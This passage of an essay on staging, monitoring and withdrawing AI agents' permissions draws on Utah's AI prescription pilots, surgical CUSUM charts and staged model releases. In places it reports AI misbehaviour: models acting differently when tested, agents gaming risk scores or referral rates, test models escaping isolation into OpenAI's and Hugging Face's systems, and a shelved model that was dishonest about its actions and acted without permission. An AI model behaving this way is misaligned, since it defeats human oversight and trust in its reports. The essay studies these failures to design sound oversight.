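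The state had a good answer for the first phase, when a doctor approved each renewal. Suspension would have prevented little harm and stopped the collection of evidence. But the board was mainly worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving renewals in advance, and their approval in the first phase doesn't address that. The American College of Physicians similarly argued that agreement with reviewers doesn't by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed the board, warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the software proposes. It wanted records of when doctors overrule the AI, which would help show whether they are really checking its proposals.

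A more specific dispute was about medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not the latest kidney test or a new diagnosis. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video visit, but not require either. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. Pharmacists and telehealth doctors also often renew prescriptions without full records.

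The memorandum argued, less convincingly, that the permitted list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But it also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring recent laboratory results for blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone. Patients on blood thinners would also answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, get only 30 days' supply at first, and see a doctor after about 90 days. These proposals bring the pilot closer to privileging by setting separate conditions for each kind of drug. The state's slides confirm that one drug has been removed from the list.

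Relations have since improved. The Utah Medical Board heard from outside experts in June and discussed a working group with the AI office, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that the group now exists and that Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months into the pilot. The founders had told *Fortune* in January that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. A slow start isn't bad for safety, but it means the pilot has so far tested an AI that proposes renewals to doctors, rather than one that issues them alone.

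### The later pilots

Utah has since approved other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October launch included evaluators from outside the companies, which fixes one weakness of the early Doctronic data.

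Nolla's AI issues first prescriptions for acne, which is harder than renewing them because no doctor has already chosen the drug. It may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the pilot run for 12 months from the day Nolla opens the service to customers, and states that the waiver isn't an endorsement of the product.

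Legion's AI renews psychiatric medication under the strictest of the three agreements. The AI must pass a patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. To meet the Utah Department of Commerce's pass marks, it also needs doctors to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

| Pilot | Doctor approves in advance | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Later checks | Upper limit on serious failures if the first stage has none |
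|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | 1.2% |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | 1.2%, if each request comes from a different patient |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | Weekly sample | 3% |

Nolla's first stage is much shorter, but a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong blood thinner. In all three pilots, the second stage is four times as large as the first. Even if the first stage has no serious failures, the expected number in the second could still be 12 (3 × 4). Under the doubling rule, Doctronic's second phase would begin with 250 patients instead of 1,000.

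The final stage provides evidence slowly. If Doctronic renewed 20,000 prescriptions a year and doctors reviewed 5% of them, they would review 1,000 a year. At that pace, it would take 30 years to collect the 30,000 cases without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The company would learn more from the same reviewers if they spent most of their time on the drugs that can do the most harm.

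### Promoting agents by score

Legion's pass marks are one form of promotion by score. Some companies, including Amazon, also give AI agents wider permissions when their scores are high enough. Its use at a large company is evidence that the method is practical, but doesn't show whether promoted agents do less harm.

The rule is attractive because everyone knows it in advance, so a manager who is fond of the agent or impatient for savings can't promote the agent early. But a pass mark on a modest sample often gives the wrong result. To pass its first stage, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 cases. An agent with a true agreement rate of only 97% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time.

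Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. An agent would pass with four disagreements over drug interactions that could kill a patient, but fail with five over missing paperwork. And if doctors reviewing Legion's decisions agree with each other only about as often as Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI, an agent as good as a typical doctor would almost certainly fail. Reviewers would then feel pressure to agree more easily. Psychiatric renewals may well be more clear-cut, but the state could check by having two doctors independently review the same sample before it sets the pass mark.

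Combining several measures into one score can also let an agent make up for errors with speed and pleasantness. Suppose a company gives up to 60 points for correct decisions, 20 for speed and 20 for customer satisfaction, and promotes agents at 90. An agent that is right 95% of the time earns 57 points for accuracy and could reach 95 in total by being fast and pleasant. One that is right 99% of the time but works slowly and refuses more requests might earn 59.4 for accuracy, 12 for speed and 16 for satisfaction, and fail with 87.4. The company would then promote the agent that makes five times as many errors. It can avoid this by setting a separate minimum standard for each serious kind of failure.

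### Licensing AI systems

Scores and stages apply to one operator at a time. Bressman and colleagues (2025) and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) have proposed that governments license clinical AI, somewhat as they license doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that medicine needs a common standard for when AI tools are ready to practise, because they increasingly do the work of clinicians. TechTarget reports that he compares such a standard with those that came to protect patients from badly trained doctors.

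Utah is considering a version of this idea. The state's slides outline a process in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the division that disciplines doctors would enforce the rules from then on. The slides describe this as a hypothesis, alongside alternatives such as requiring evidence from monitored trials or keeping AI permanently under a doctor's oversight.

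A licence would help hospitals that can't test an AI system themselves, and a shared record of failures could prevent an operator from quietly passing on a bad agent, as hospitals did with Duntsch. There is some evidence that entry examinations identify doctors who will later cause problems, though nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (2007), Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 Canadian doctors and found that those with low marks for communication later received more complaints.

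Deciding what the licence covers is difficult because a company can replace an agent's model at any time. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of a related problem she calls "scope creep". Once a hospital has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without anyone examining it as closely as before.

The threat of losing their licence, and with it their livelihood, encourages doctors to be careful. Software can't be deterred this way, so the penalties have to fall on the company. Doctronic's terms of service said the company couldn't be held liable for malpractice and limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's memorandum proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewal decisions. Public Citizen opposes treating software like a doctor at all, because patients might assume that it has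 a doctor's judgement and duties.

These objections are reasons to design a licence carefully and to hold the company responsible for what its system does, but they don't show that having no common standard would be better. A licence can only be a minimum, so a licensed AI system, like a newly hired doctor, would still need checks at each hospital.

### Whether a supervised record carries over

Every scheme in this section depends on the assumption that an agent that does well under supervision will do as well without it. In medicine, the evidence for this is mixed. Patients of the recent hip-replacement trainees described earlier had more repeat operations when the trainee was unsupervised than when supervised, but there was no such increase in previous years.

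The most predictable problem for an agent is that harder cases arrive later. The first patients to try a new service may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones, and Utah acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how Doctronic's users differ from other patients. Suppose an agent fails on 0.2% of simple cases and 3% of complicated ones. If complicated cases rise from 5% of its work to 40%, its overall failure rate rises from 0.34% to 1.32%, even though its failure rate on each type of case is unchanged.

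Companies also seek out harder cases. Doctronic's founders hope to add injections for diabetes and, eventually, new prescriptions such as antibiotics. They also say they can adjust the system to approve more of the cases that reviewers thought it had referred unnecessarily. That would raise its approvals from 72 to as many as 81 of every 100 requests, and the extra nine would be cases on which the cautious version had never made a final decision. The operator should treat each expansion as a new permission, review a separate set of cases for it, and carry over only the part of the agent's record that concerns similar work.

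Supervision can also miss faults that matter more once the supervisor has gone. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new heart drug, the reviewer might not know about it either and also approve the renewal. The board's chair, Alan Smith, raised this concern in May, pointing out that patients may leave out part of their medical history. To measure how often this happens, a doctor could interview a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes and compare the resulting decisions with the original ones.

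A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good behaviour under obvious supervision is weaker evidence than it seems. The operator can reduce this problem by making reviewed and unreviewed cases look the same to the agent, and by choosing which to review only after the agent has finished. The first cases without advance approval are still partly a new test. The safest way to begin is to let the agent handle alone a small random share of the work it already does, while doctors keep approving the rest. If its results are worse on the cases it handles alone, the mix of patients can't be the reason, because those cases were chosen at random.

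## Monitoring results and withdrawing permissions

An agent can get worse after it has earned wider permissions, just as an experienced surgeon can. Between 1987 and 1993, the London heart surgeon Marc de Leval performed the arterial switch operation on 104 newborn babies whose two main arteries left the heart from the wrong sides. One of the first 52 babies died, then seven of the next 16. *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994) investigated whether this run of deaths was bad luck and how early a chart of the results would have given a warning.

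If the true death rate had been 5%, the chance of seven deaths in 16 operations would have been about 6 in a million. That figure overstates the evidence against luck, because de Leval and colleagues picked out those 16 patients after seeing the deaths. But the whole series contains only about 90 runs of 16 operations, so luck is a poor explanation even after allowing for that selection.

De Leval visited another hospital after the second of these deaths and again after the fifth. After the seventh, he retrained by copying another surgeon's method in every detail, and one of the next 36 babies died. A chart of deaths would have raised an alarm at patient 64, before the last two of the seven deaths. A chart that also counted near misses, in which a baby had to go back on the heart-lung machine, would have raised it at patient 59, before the last four.

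Comparing total deaths with the predicted total would not have helped, because the good early results offset the bad later ones. After 50 operations, one baby had died, compared with 3.5 deaths predicted from other hospitals' results. By patient 59, the two totals were equal, even though three of the last seven babies had died.

### Why nobody acted in Bristol

The children's heart unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had worse results for much longer. The public inquiry (BRI Inquiry, 2001) estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one died there after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical English unit. Differences between the patients did not explain the gap.

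The doctors recorded deaths, held meetings about them and sent figures to a national register every year. The BRI Inquiry also recounts that Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, was worried soon after he arrived in 1988. But no organisation had the job of acting on the figures. The advisory group for specialised services thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was monitoring quality, and the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was doing so.

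The doctors also believed in "learning curves" and expected results to improve with time. Bristol's results had not necessarily worsened, but they did not improve as other units' did. An operator who expects an agent to learn could excuse bad results in the same way for years.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) later applied a monitoring test to the Bristol records. The test compares a unit's results with an outside standard, so it needed the national register. It could have raised an alarm once the register for 1991 came out, so some of the excess deaths probably came after it would have given a warning.

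### How a CUSUM chart works

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running score that rises with each failure and falls with each success. The score never drops below zero, so a long good run can't build up credit that hides later failures. When the score reaches a threshold, the chart signals. In *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality*, Woodall, Fogel and Steiner advise against the test that Spiegelhalter and colleagues used, because that test lets some credit build up. They also point out that the chart de Leval called a CUSUM was a different kind of test.

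Write Cₜ for the score after case t and Wₜ for the points from that case. The chart starts at C₀ = 0, and after each case

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ).

The simplest version gives every failure the same points. This is unfair to a surgeon who takes the sickest patients, so Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, made the points depend on each patient's risk before the operation. Let p be the expected chance of failure for this patient, and R the change in odds that the chart should detect. (Odds are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success.) Then

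W = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) after a failure, and
W = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) after a success.

Each score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the result if the odds of failure had been multiplied by R, divided by its probability if the odds had not changed. With R = 2, the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise a 5% risk to 9.5% and a 30% risk to 46%. For a patient with a 5% risk, a failure adds 0.64 and a success subtracts 0.05, so it takes about 13 successes to cancel one failure. For a patient with a 30% risk, a failure adds only 0.43 and a success subtracts 0.26.

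Here is a short series with a threshold of 2, which is lower than a real chart would use.

| Case | Expected risk | Result | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Success | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | Failure | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 30% | Failure | +0.43 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 30% | Success | −0.26 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5% | Failure | +0.64 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 5% | Success | −0.05 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 5% | Failure | +0.64 | 2.04 (signal) |

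Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Without risk adjustment, the chart signalled that the trainees were doing unusually well: 2.5% of their patients had died, compared with 6.6% overall. With risk adjustment, the signal disappeared because the trainees had been getting the easy cases. The unadjusted chart also signalled that one experienced surgeon was doing badly, and adjustment removed that signal too.

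### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Steiner and colleagues chose 4.5, at which their chart would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years at that hospital, if nothing had changed. If the odds of death doubled, it would signal after 215 patients on average. A chart that added up actual minus expected deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, would take 485 patients.

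A false alarm every 9,600 cases would mean about one a day at the clinic that renews 10,000 prescriptions a day. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer much faster than it slows detection. By a standard approximation, each increase of 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays detection by a fixed number of cases. If the clinic expects failures in 2% of renewals, a threshold of 11 would give a false alarm roughly once in three years and still detect a doubling of the failure rate after about 1,400 cases.

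The clinic handles 1,400 cases in a few hours, so the 30-day wait for outcomes matters far more than the choice of threshold. If the odds of failure doubled, there would be nearly 6,000 extra failures during that wait.

### Signalling competence

An ordinary CUSUM chart is based on the initial assumption that performance is acceptable, so it is poorly suited to beginners, who may trigger a signal just because they are new. Duclos and colleagues observed in their study of young thyroid surgeons that the usual monitoring tools do not account for gradual learning.

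The learning-curve CUSUM instead assumes that the learner is not yet competent. Successes raise the score, and the chart signals when the evidence of competence is strong enough. *Learning curve for full-endoscopic lumbar decompression via interlaminar approach*, a study of keyhole back surgery, set the acceptable failure rate at 20% and the unacceptable one at 40%. With those rates, a success adds ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 and a failure subtracts ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69. The score again can't fall below zero, so early failures don't count against the learner indefinitely. *Learning curve for microscopic unilateral laminectomy for bilateral decompression surgery* describes the next step, switching to an ordinary CUSUM once the surgeon has passed.

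Both studies counted an operation as a failure if it took too long, so they measured speed more than safety. The method also gives a bad learner unlimited attempts to pass. With an illustrative threshold of 2, seven successes in a row are enough, and a learner who fails 40% of the time has about a 3% chance of starting such a run at any given case. Over hundreds of cases, such a learner will almost certainly pass. An operator should therefore set a maximum number of cases as well as a threshold, and stop the trial if the agent hasn't passed by then.

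### Whether charts help patients

A chart prevents harm only if people respond to it. The best evidence comes from a French trial that Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) report in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*. They randomly assigned 40 surgical departments to receive control charts or continue as usual, and compared results for 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery before or after the charts were introduced.

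The charts were simpler than CUSUMs. Each showed the quarterly rate of deaths, repeat operations or other serious events, with limits around the hospital's own average. Staff hung them as posters in the operating theatre. In each department, a surgeon and a colleague learned to read the charts, led team meetings about them, kept a log of changes and drew up a plan for improvement.

The rate of major adverse events was 0.9 percentage points lower in departments with charts than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one fewer event for every 114 patients. The odds of death were 16% lower (confidence interval 1% to 29%). Before adjustment, major events rose slightly in the departments with charts, from 10.9% to 11.1%, and rose more in the others, from 11.0% to 12.0%. The programme may therefore have mainly kept outcomes from getting worse.

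In the nine hospitals that followed the programme most closely, the odds of a major event fell by 16% relative to the control group, compared with 7% in the other eleven. But the trial didn't assign how closely each hospital followed the programme, and a well-run department may be better at both holding meetings and preventing complications. A typical hospital had only three signals in two years, so much of the benefit may have come from regular meetings and closer attention. The trial is good evidence for the programme as a whole but only weakly supports any particular chart, so an operator who buys a dashboard and never discusses its results shouldn't expect the same benefit.

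### Charting an agent's cases

Someone other than the agent or the pharmacist who approved the decision should judge whether each case was a failure. The grader shouldn't know whether the agent or the staff handled the case. A change of grader can look like a change in the agent, so the clinic should have new graders score some old cases and compare the results with the original scores.

Definitions matter just as much. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) compared two national sources on Bristol and found about 34 excess deaths in each. But the death rate for arterial switches and similar operations was 58% in hospital records and 19% in the surgeons' register. The two sources covered different years and recorded operations differently. A chart for switches alone would have looked very different depending on the source.

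Outcomes that arrive late can distort a chart as well as delay it. A patient who bleeds may be in hospital within five days, but the clinic can't call a renewal successful until day 30. If it enters each result as soon as it arrives, the first month's results will be almost entirely failures. The clinic can avoid this by scoring all cases at day 30. If it then counts every patient it hasn't heard from as a success, it will miss those who went to another hospital or died, so it can phone a random sample of silent patients to check.

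The clinic can get a faster warning from a second chart of near misses, such as wrong doses that a pharmacist caught or dangerous actions that the software blocked. Near misses are more common than injuries and are known within hours. But they are an imperfect substitute. After de Leval retrained, four more babies had to go back on the heart-lung machine, and none of them died. A rise in caught errors may also just mean that the pharmacists are paying more attention, which the clinic can check by planting errors and counting how many they catch.

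Some disasters are too rare for a chart to detect in time. *Debate*, a comparison of monitoring methods, simulated a death rate of 2% where 1% was expected, and only 32% of risk-adjusted CUSUM charts were above their limit at patient 200. If the clinic expects one fatal bleed in 10,000 cases and the rate doubles, a chart with a threshold of 4.5 would take about 100,000 cases to signal, and around 20 patients would have died by then. The clinic should instead treat a single such death as a signal.

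Running many charts multiplies the false alarms. Suppose the operator keeps a chart for each of 50 groups of drugs at each of ten clinics. If each of these 500 charts gives a false alarm every nine years, there will be about one a week. Woodall and colleagues mention a far larger case, in which English health officials used CUSUM charts to follow more than 200,000 indicators. To reduce false alarms, the operator can raise the thresholds or combine rare drugs into one chart. It should also pool data from all ten clinics in one chart to catch faults that the agent's copies share, and keep the separate charts to catch faults that affect only one clinic.

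### Responding to a signal

A signal shows that results have been worse than expected, but it doesn't show why. The family doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients in England for more than two decades. Spiegelhalter, in *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, recalls finding that proper monitoring could have identified him as unusual after about 40 deaths, possibly saving more than 200 people. But in a second statement, Spiegelhalter (2025) describes a pilot system that would have signalled for 12 family doctors in the 1990s, including Shipman. The other 11 may have worked in retirement communities, caring for elderly patients who were dying at home.

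Steiner and colleagues therefore want an independent clinician to examine the deaths that led to each signal. The cause may be a risk missing from the model, or poor care by somebody else on the team. Likewise, an agent may fail because the clinic introduced a new form or a pharmacy changed its software.

The investigation can take time, and patients need protection meanwhile. *Facing up to surgical deaths* distinguishes detecting poor performance, where any suspicion should be enough to act, from disciplining a surgeon, which requires near certainty. Acting on suspicion is easier with agents, because a wrongful suspension can ruin a surgeon's career, while an agent loses nothing if a pharmacist approves its work for a week. The clinic can therefore restrict the agent first and investigate afterwards.

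The response can become stricter as evidence of a problem grows. Suppose the clinic sets an alert at 7 and an alarm at 11 on the chart for blood thinners. At the alert, pharmacists read the recent failures and check 20% of blood thinner renewals instead of 5%. At the alarm, the agent needs advance approval for every blood thinner at all ten clinics. If investigators find that the cause could affect other drugs, or can't find a cause within a few days, the operator suspends the agent's permission for those drugs too. After a preventable death, the operator immediately suspends permission for that kind of case, whatever the chart shows.

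The last resort is to return all the work to the staff, which is possible only if there are enough of them. If each pharmacist can handle 50 renewals a day, 10,000 a day would take 200 pharmacists, and a clinic that has relied on its agent for a year won't have them. It needs to plan ahead, for example by arranging short emergency supplies for stable patients and appointments for the rest. The limited number of staff is another reason to withdraw permissions for one kind of case at a time.

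The operator should write the rules for withdrawing permissions before the agent starts. In 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants after a run of deaths. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to the programme's 371 operations. At the end of the series, three of the seven indicated too many deaths. When people choose a test after seeing bad results, nobody can calculate how likely a false alarm was. An operator who wants to keep a profitable agent running could also choose a test that shows no problem.

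Hasty repairs can make things worse. After visiting the other hospital, de Leval stopped routinely using a drug that later analysis suggested had been protecting his patients. Going back to a complete set-up that worked is safer than changing one part after another while patients are at risk. Once the operator believes it has fixed the fault, it can use a learning-curve CUSUM starting from zero to judge when the agent is ready to regain its permissions.

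### Avoiding hard cases

The main objection to monitoring is that clinicians will protect their records by refusing the sickest patients. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgeons' results in the early 1990s. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that publication in the two states shifted bypass surgery towards healthier patients and led to worse outcomes, especially for the sickest. But Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found no sign that older people in New York had lost access to bypass surgery, and their death rates fell faster than elsewhere. These studies concern published results, whereas the French departments discussed their charts in private, which gave them less reason to turn patients away.

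Risk adjustment should remove much of the temptation to avoid hard cases. On the CUSUM chart above, when a surgeon's results are exactly as expected, the score falls by an average of 0.01 points per patient at 5% risk and 0.05 at 30%, so it falls faster with hard cases. But when the model gives patients a 30% risk and the surgeon can see that it is really 50%, each one adds an average of 0.08 points. The surgeon therefore has a reason to avoid patients whose risk the model underestimates. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons allowed to add their own estimates of difficulty could inflate them, knowingly or not, until they always seemed to do better than expected. An agent that writes the notes used to calculate its risk scores could do the same, so the scores should come from records it can't edit.

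An agent can lower its failure rate by passing hard cases to a person. Suppose it fails on 1% of 9,000 routine renewals a day and 11% of 1,000 difficult ones, or 2% overall. If it begins to refer all the difficult ones, its failure rate falls to 1%, although it has become no better at handling renewals. Staff then have 1,000 more cases a day, and patients wait longer. Cursor's model similarly learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. An agent that isn't being trained on its results won't change its behavior in response to them, but the company that sells it might make it more cautious before a review.

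The operator can keep a second chart that signals when the agent refers patients more or less often than expected. The operator should also measure results for every patient assigned to the agent, including those it referred, and have the agent privately record what it would have done for a random sample of the referred patients. If those answers were nearly always right, the agent is referring too many patients. If they were often wrong, the referrals are protecting patients, and the clinic needs more pharmacists to take them.

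## Releasing new versions and re-checking them after updates

An agent with a year of good results can have its model replaced overnight. The operator then has to decide which of the old version's permissions the new version should keep. The developer has already made a similar decision about who would get the new model first.

### How developers stage a release

A cautious developer lets its own staff use a new model first, then selected outsiders, then a small random share of ordinary users, and finally everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents the company's safeguards in a similar order. Researchers contain a model in isolated environments, then test and closely monitor it while staff use it, and add protections against large-scale misuse when it is released generally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes an attempt to predict misbehaviour by simulating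 deployment on the company's internal coding traffic.

Each group of users reveals different faults. Staff report problems quickly, but most are engineers, and a model that suits them may confuse a patient. Selected outsiders use the model for other kinds of work, though they are often more careful than the public. Randomly assigning ordinary users to the old or new version gives the first fair comparison of the two, and it limits the harm if the new one is worse. If the new version fails one percentage point more often, the clinic's 30-day wait for outcomes would lead to 3,000 extra failures if that version handled every renewal, and 150 if it handled 5% of them.

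OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example of releasing a model in stages. In February, the company published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned between releases. In one survey, readers gave the full model's texts a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students had already published their own model of the same size in August, which shows that holding a model back gains time only until someone else releases a similar one.

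### Limiting the audience or the powers

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The staged release gave defenders a head start of about two months, though it's hard to say how many attacks this prevented.

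OpenAI instead limited the powers of GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but reserve its most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, and later for more defenders. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

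Limiting who can use an agent does little to contain it if it can reach outside systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal security tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models was unreleased and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Likewise, if a clinic opens its agent to only ten patients but gives it the password to every medical record, the agent could still harm any patient with a record there.

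### A version that got worse

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about which actions it had taken. It also acted without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

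Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed a large improvement in this respect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra failed different tests, but these results still show that safety can improve greatly in one version and worsen in the next, even as general ability keeps rising. Operators therefore can't assume from a small change in the version number that an agent will behave much as before.

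### Who bears the risk of a gradual release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that introducing powerful AI gradually gives people and institutions time to understand it, adapt and write rules. Developers also learn from real users, who do things no tester thought of. If developers release many small improvements instead of one large one after years of secret work, they can more easily tell which change caused a problem.

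The main objection to staged releases is that early users bear the risk of a test that mostly benefits the developer and later users. Few people know they are in the first 5% to get a new version, and Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's security tests. The developer may also learn little if it moves to the next stage before slow harms appear.

The objection applies more to hurried or secret stages than to staging itself, because a sudden release to everyone would expose more people. But developers could also test for longer before any release. Live use is justified for finding faults that only live use can reveal. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty appeared in internal tests, so it would have been wrong to try the model on 1% of users to see whether they were harmed.

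### How much of the old record still counts

Suppose the clinic's agent has handled 1,000 cases without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. The developer then replaces the model. If the clinic counts each old case as half a case, the record is worth 500 cases and the limit rises to 0.6%. More generally, write w for the weight of an old case, and n_old and n_new for the numbers of clean cases with each version. Then

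upper limit = 3 / (w × n_old + n_new).

After 500 clean cases with the new version, the limit is back to 0.3%.

Statisticians have a similar method for using old data in a new study. *Power prior distributions for regression models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) proposes raising the probability of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For a clean record of 1,000 cases, that probability is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and raising it to the power 0.5 gives (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, the same as for a clean record of 500 cases. The method makes the discount consistent, but someone still has to choose the power.

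The best way to justify a weight is to run the new version on the old cases. If it makes the same decision in 970 of the 1,000, and independent reviewers find the other 30 decisions safe, the clinic can carry over most of the record. If the reviewers find three of the 30 dangerous, the new version has failed three times in 1,000 cases, and giving the old record less weight does not remove those failures. Like shadow running, this test works best for single decisions.

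A record of harmless updates gives an operator only weak evidence for choosing a high weight, since ten harmless updates in a row are compatible with a 26% chance that the next one will be harmful.

A discount also makes sense only if the update changed the agent slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the update broke something and the new version fails on 5% of cases, and a 90% chance that it fails on 0.3%. The expected failure rate is then 0.77%, which is above the discounted limit of 0.6%. A longer record for the old version wouldn't show whether the update broke something, but 60 new cases probably would, because a version that fails on 5% of cases has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 60. The clinic should therefore have a pharmacist approve at least the first 60 cases after any change of model, however good the old record was.

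Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate can be shown from an agent's record. If each version handles 1,000 clean cases and every update halves the weight of all earlier ones, the weighted total approaches 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000 cases. The upper limit on the failure rate then never falls below 0.15%, even after decades. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, each version would have to handle about 15,000 clean cases.

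An update also makes the reviewers' experience less useful. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that updating to a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team perform worse if the new version makes mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. The clinic's pharmacists may know that the old version confused two similar drug names, and keep looking for that mistake while the new version gets doses for kidney patients wrong. They should see examples of the new version's errors before they start reviewing its work.

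None of this is possible if the developer changes the model without telling anyone. The clinic's contract should let it stay on a fixed version, and should require the developer to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for the clinic to compare it with the new one.

### Agents that change between checks

It's harder to know how far to rely on an agent's record if the agent changes while it works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety tests on such a system go out of date, because today's tests depend on the tested model being the one people will use. If a model's weights change with every conversation, a test result describes an earlier version of the model.

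The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. The assistant gradually learns that agreeing pleases people, so it refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it. An agent at the clinic could similarly learn to take patients' word that they have had a recent kidney test.

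An agent can also lose its safety training while learning something unrelated, because both depend on the same weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that extra training on an ordinary set of harmless instructions made models of that time comply with many more harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. These examples come from deliberate retraining, so they show that such side effects can happen but not how often they would occur in an agent that learns on the job.

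The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed its tests, and retesting it when it reaches the limit. The clinic could rerun the same 1,000 recorded cases every week and investigate if more than 2% of the decisions differ from the approved version's. Some differences will be improvements, so a person has to read them. Learning must be turned off during the tests, or the agent may learn to pass them without becoming safer. The Initiative also hopes that researchers will be able to check directly whether the parts of a model that produce refusals are still intact, but it acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet.

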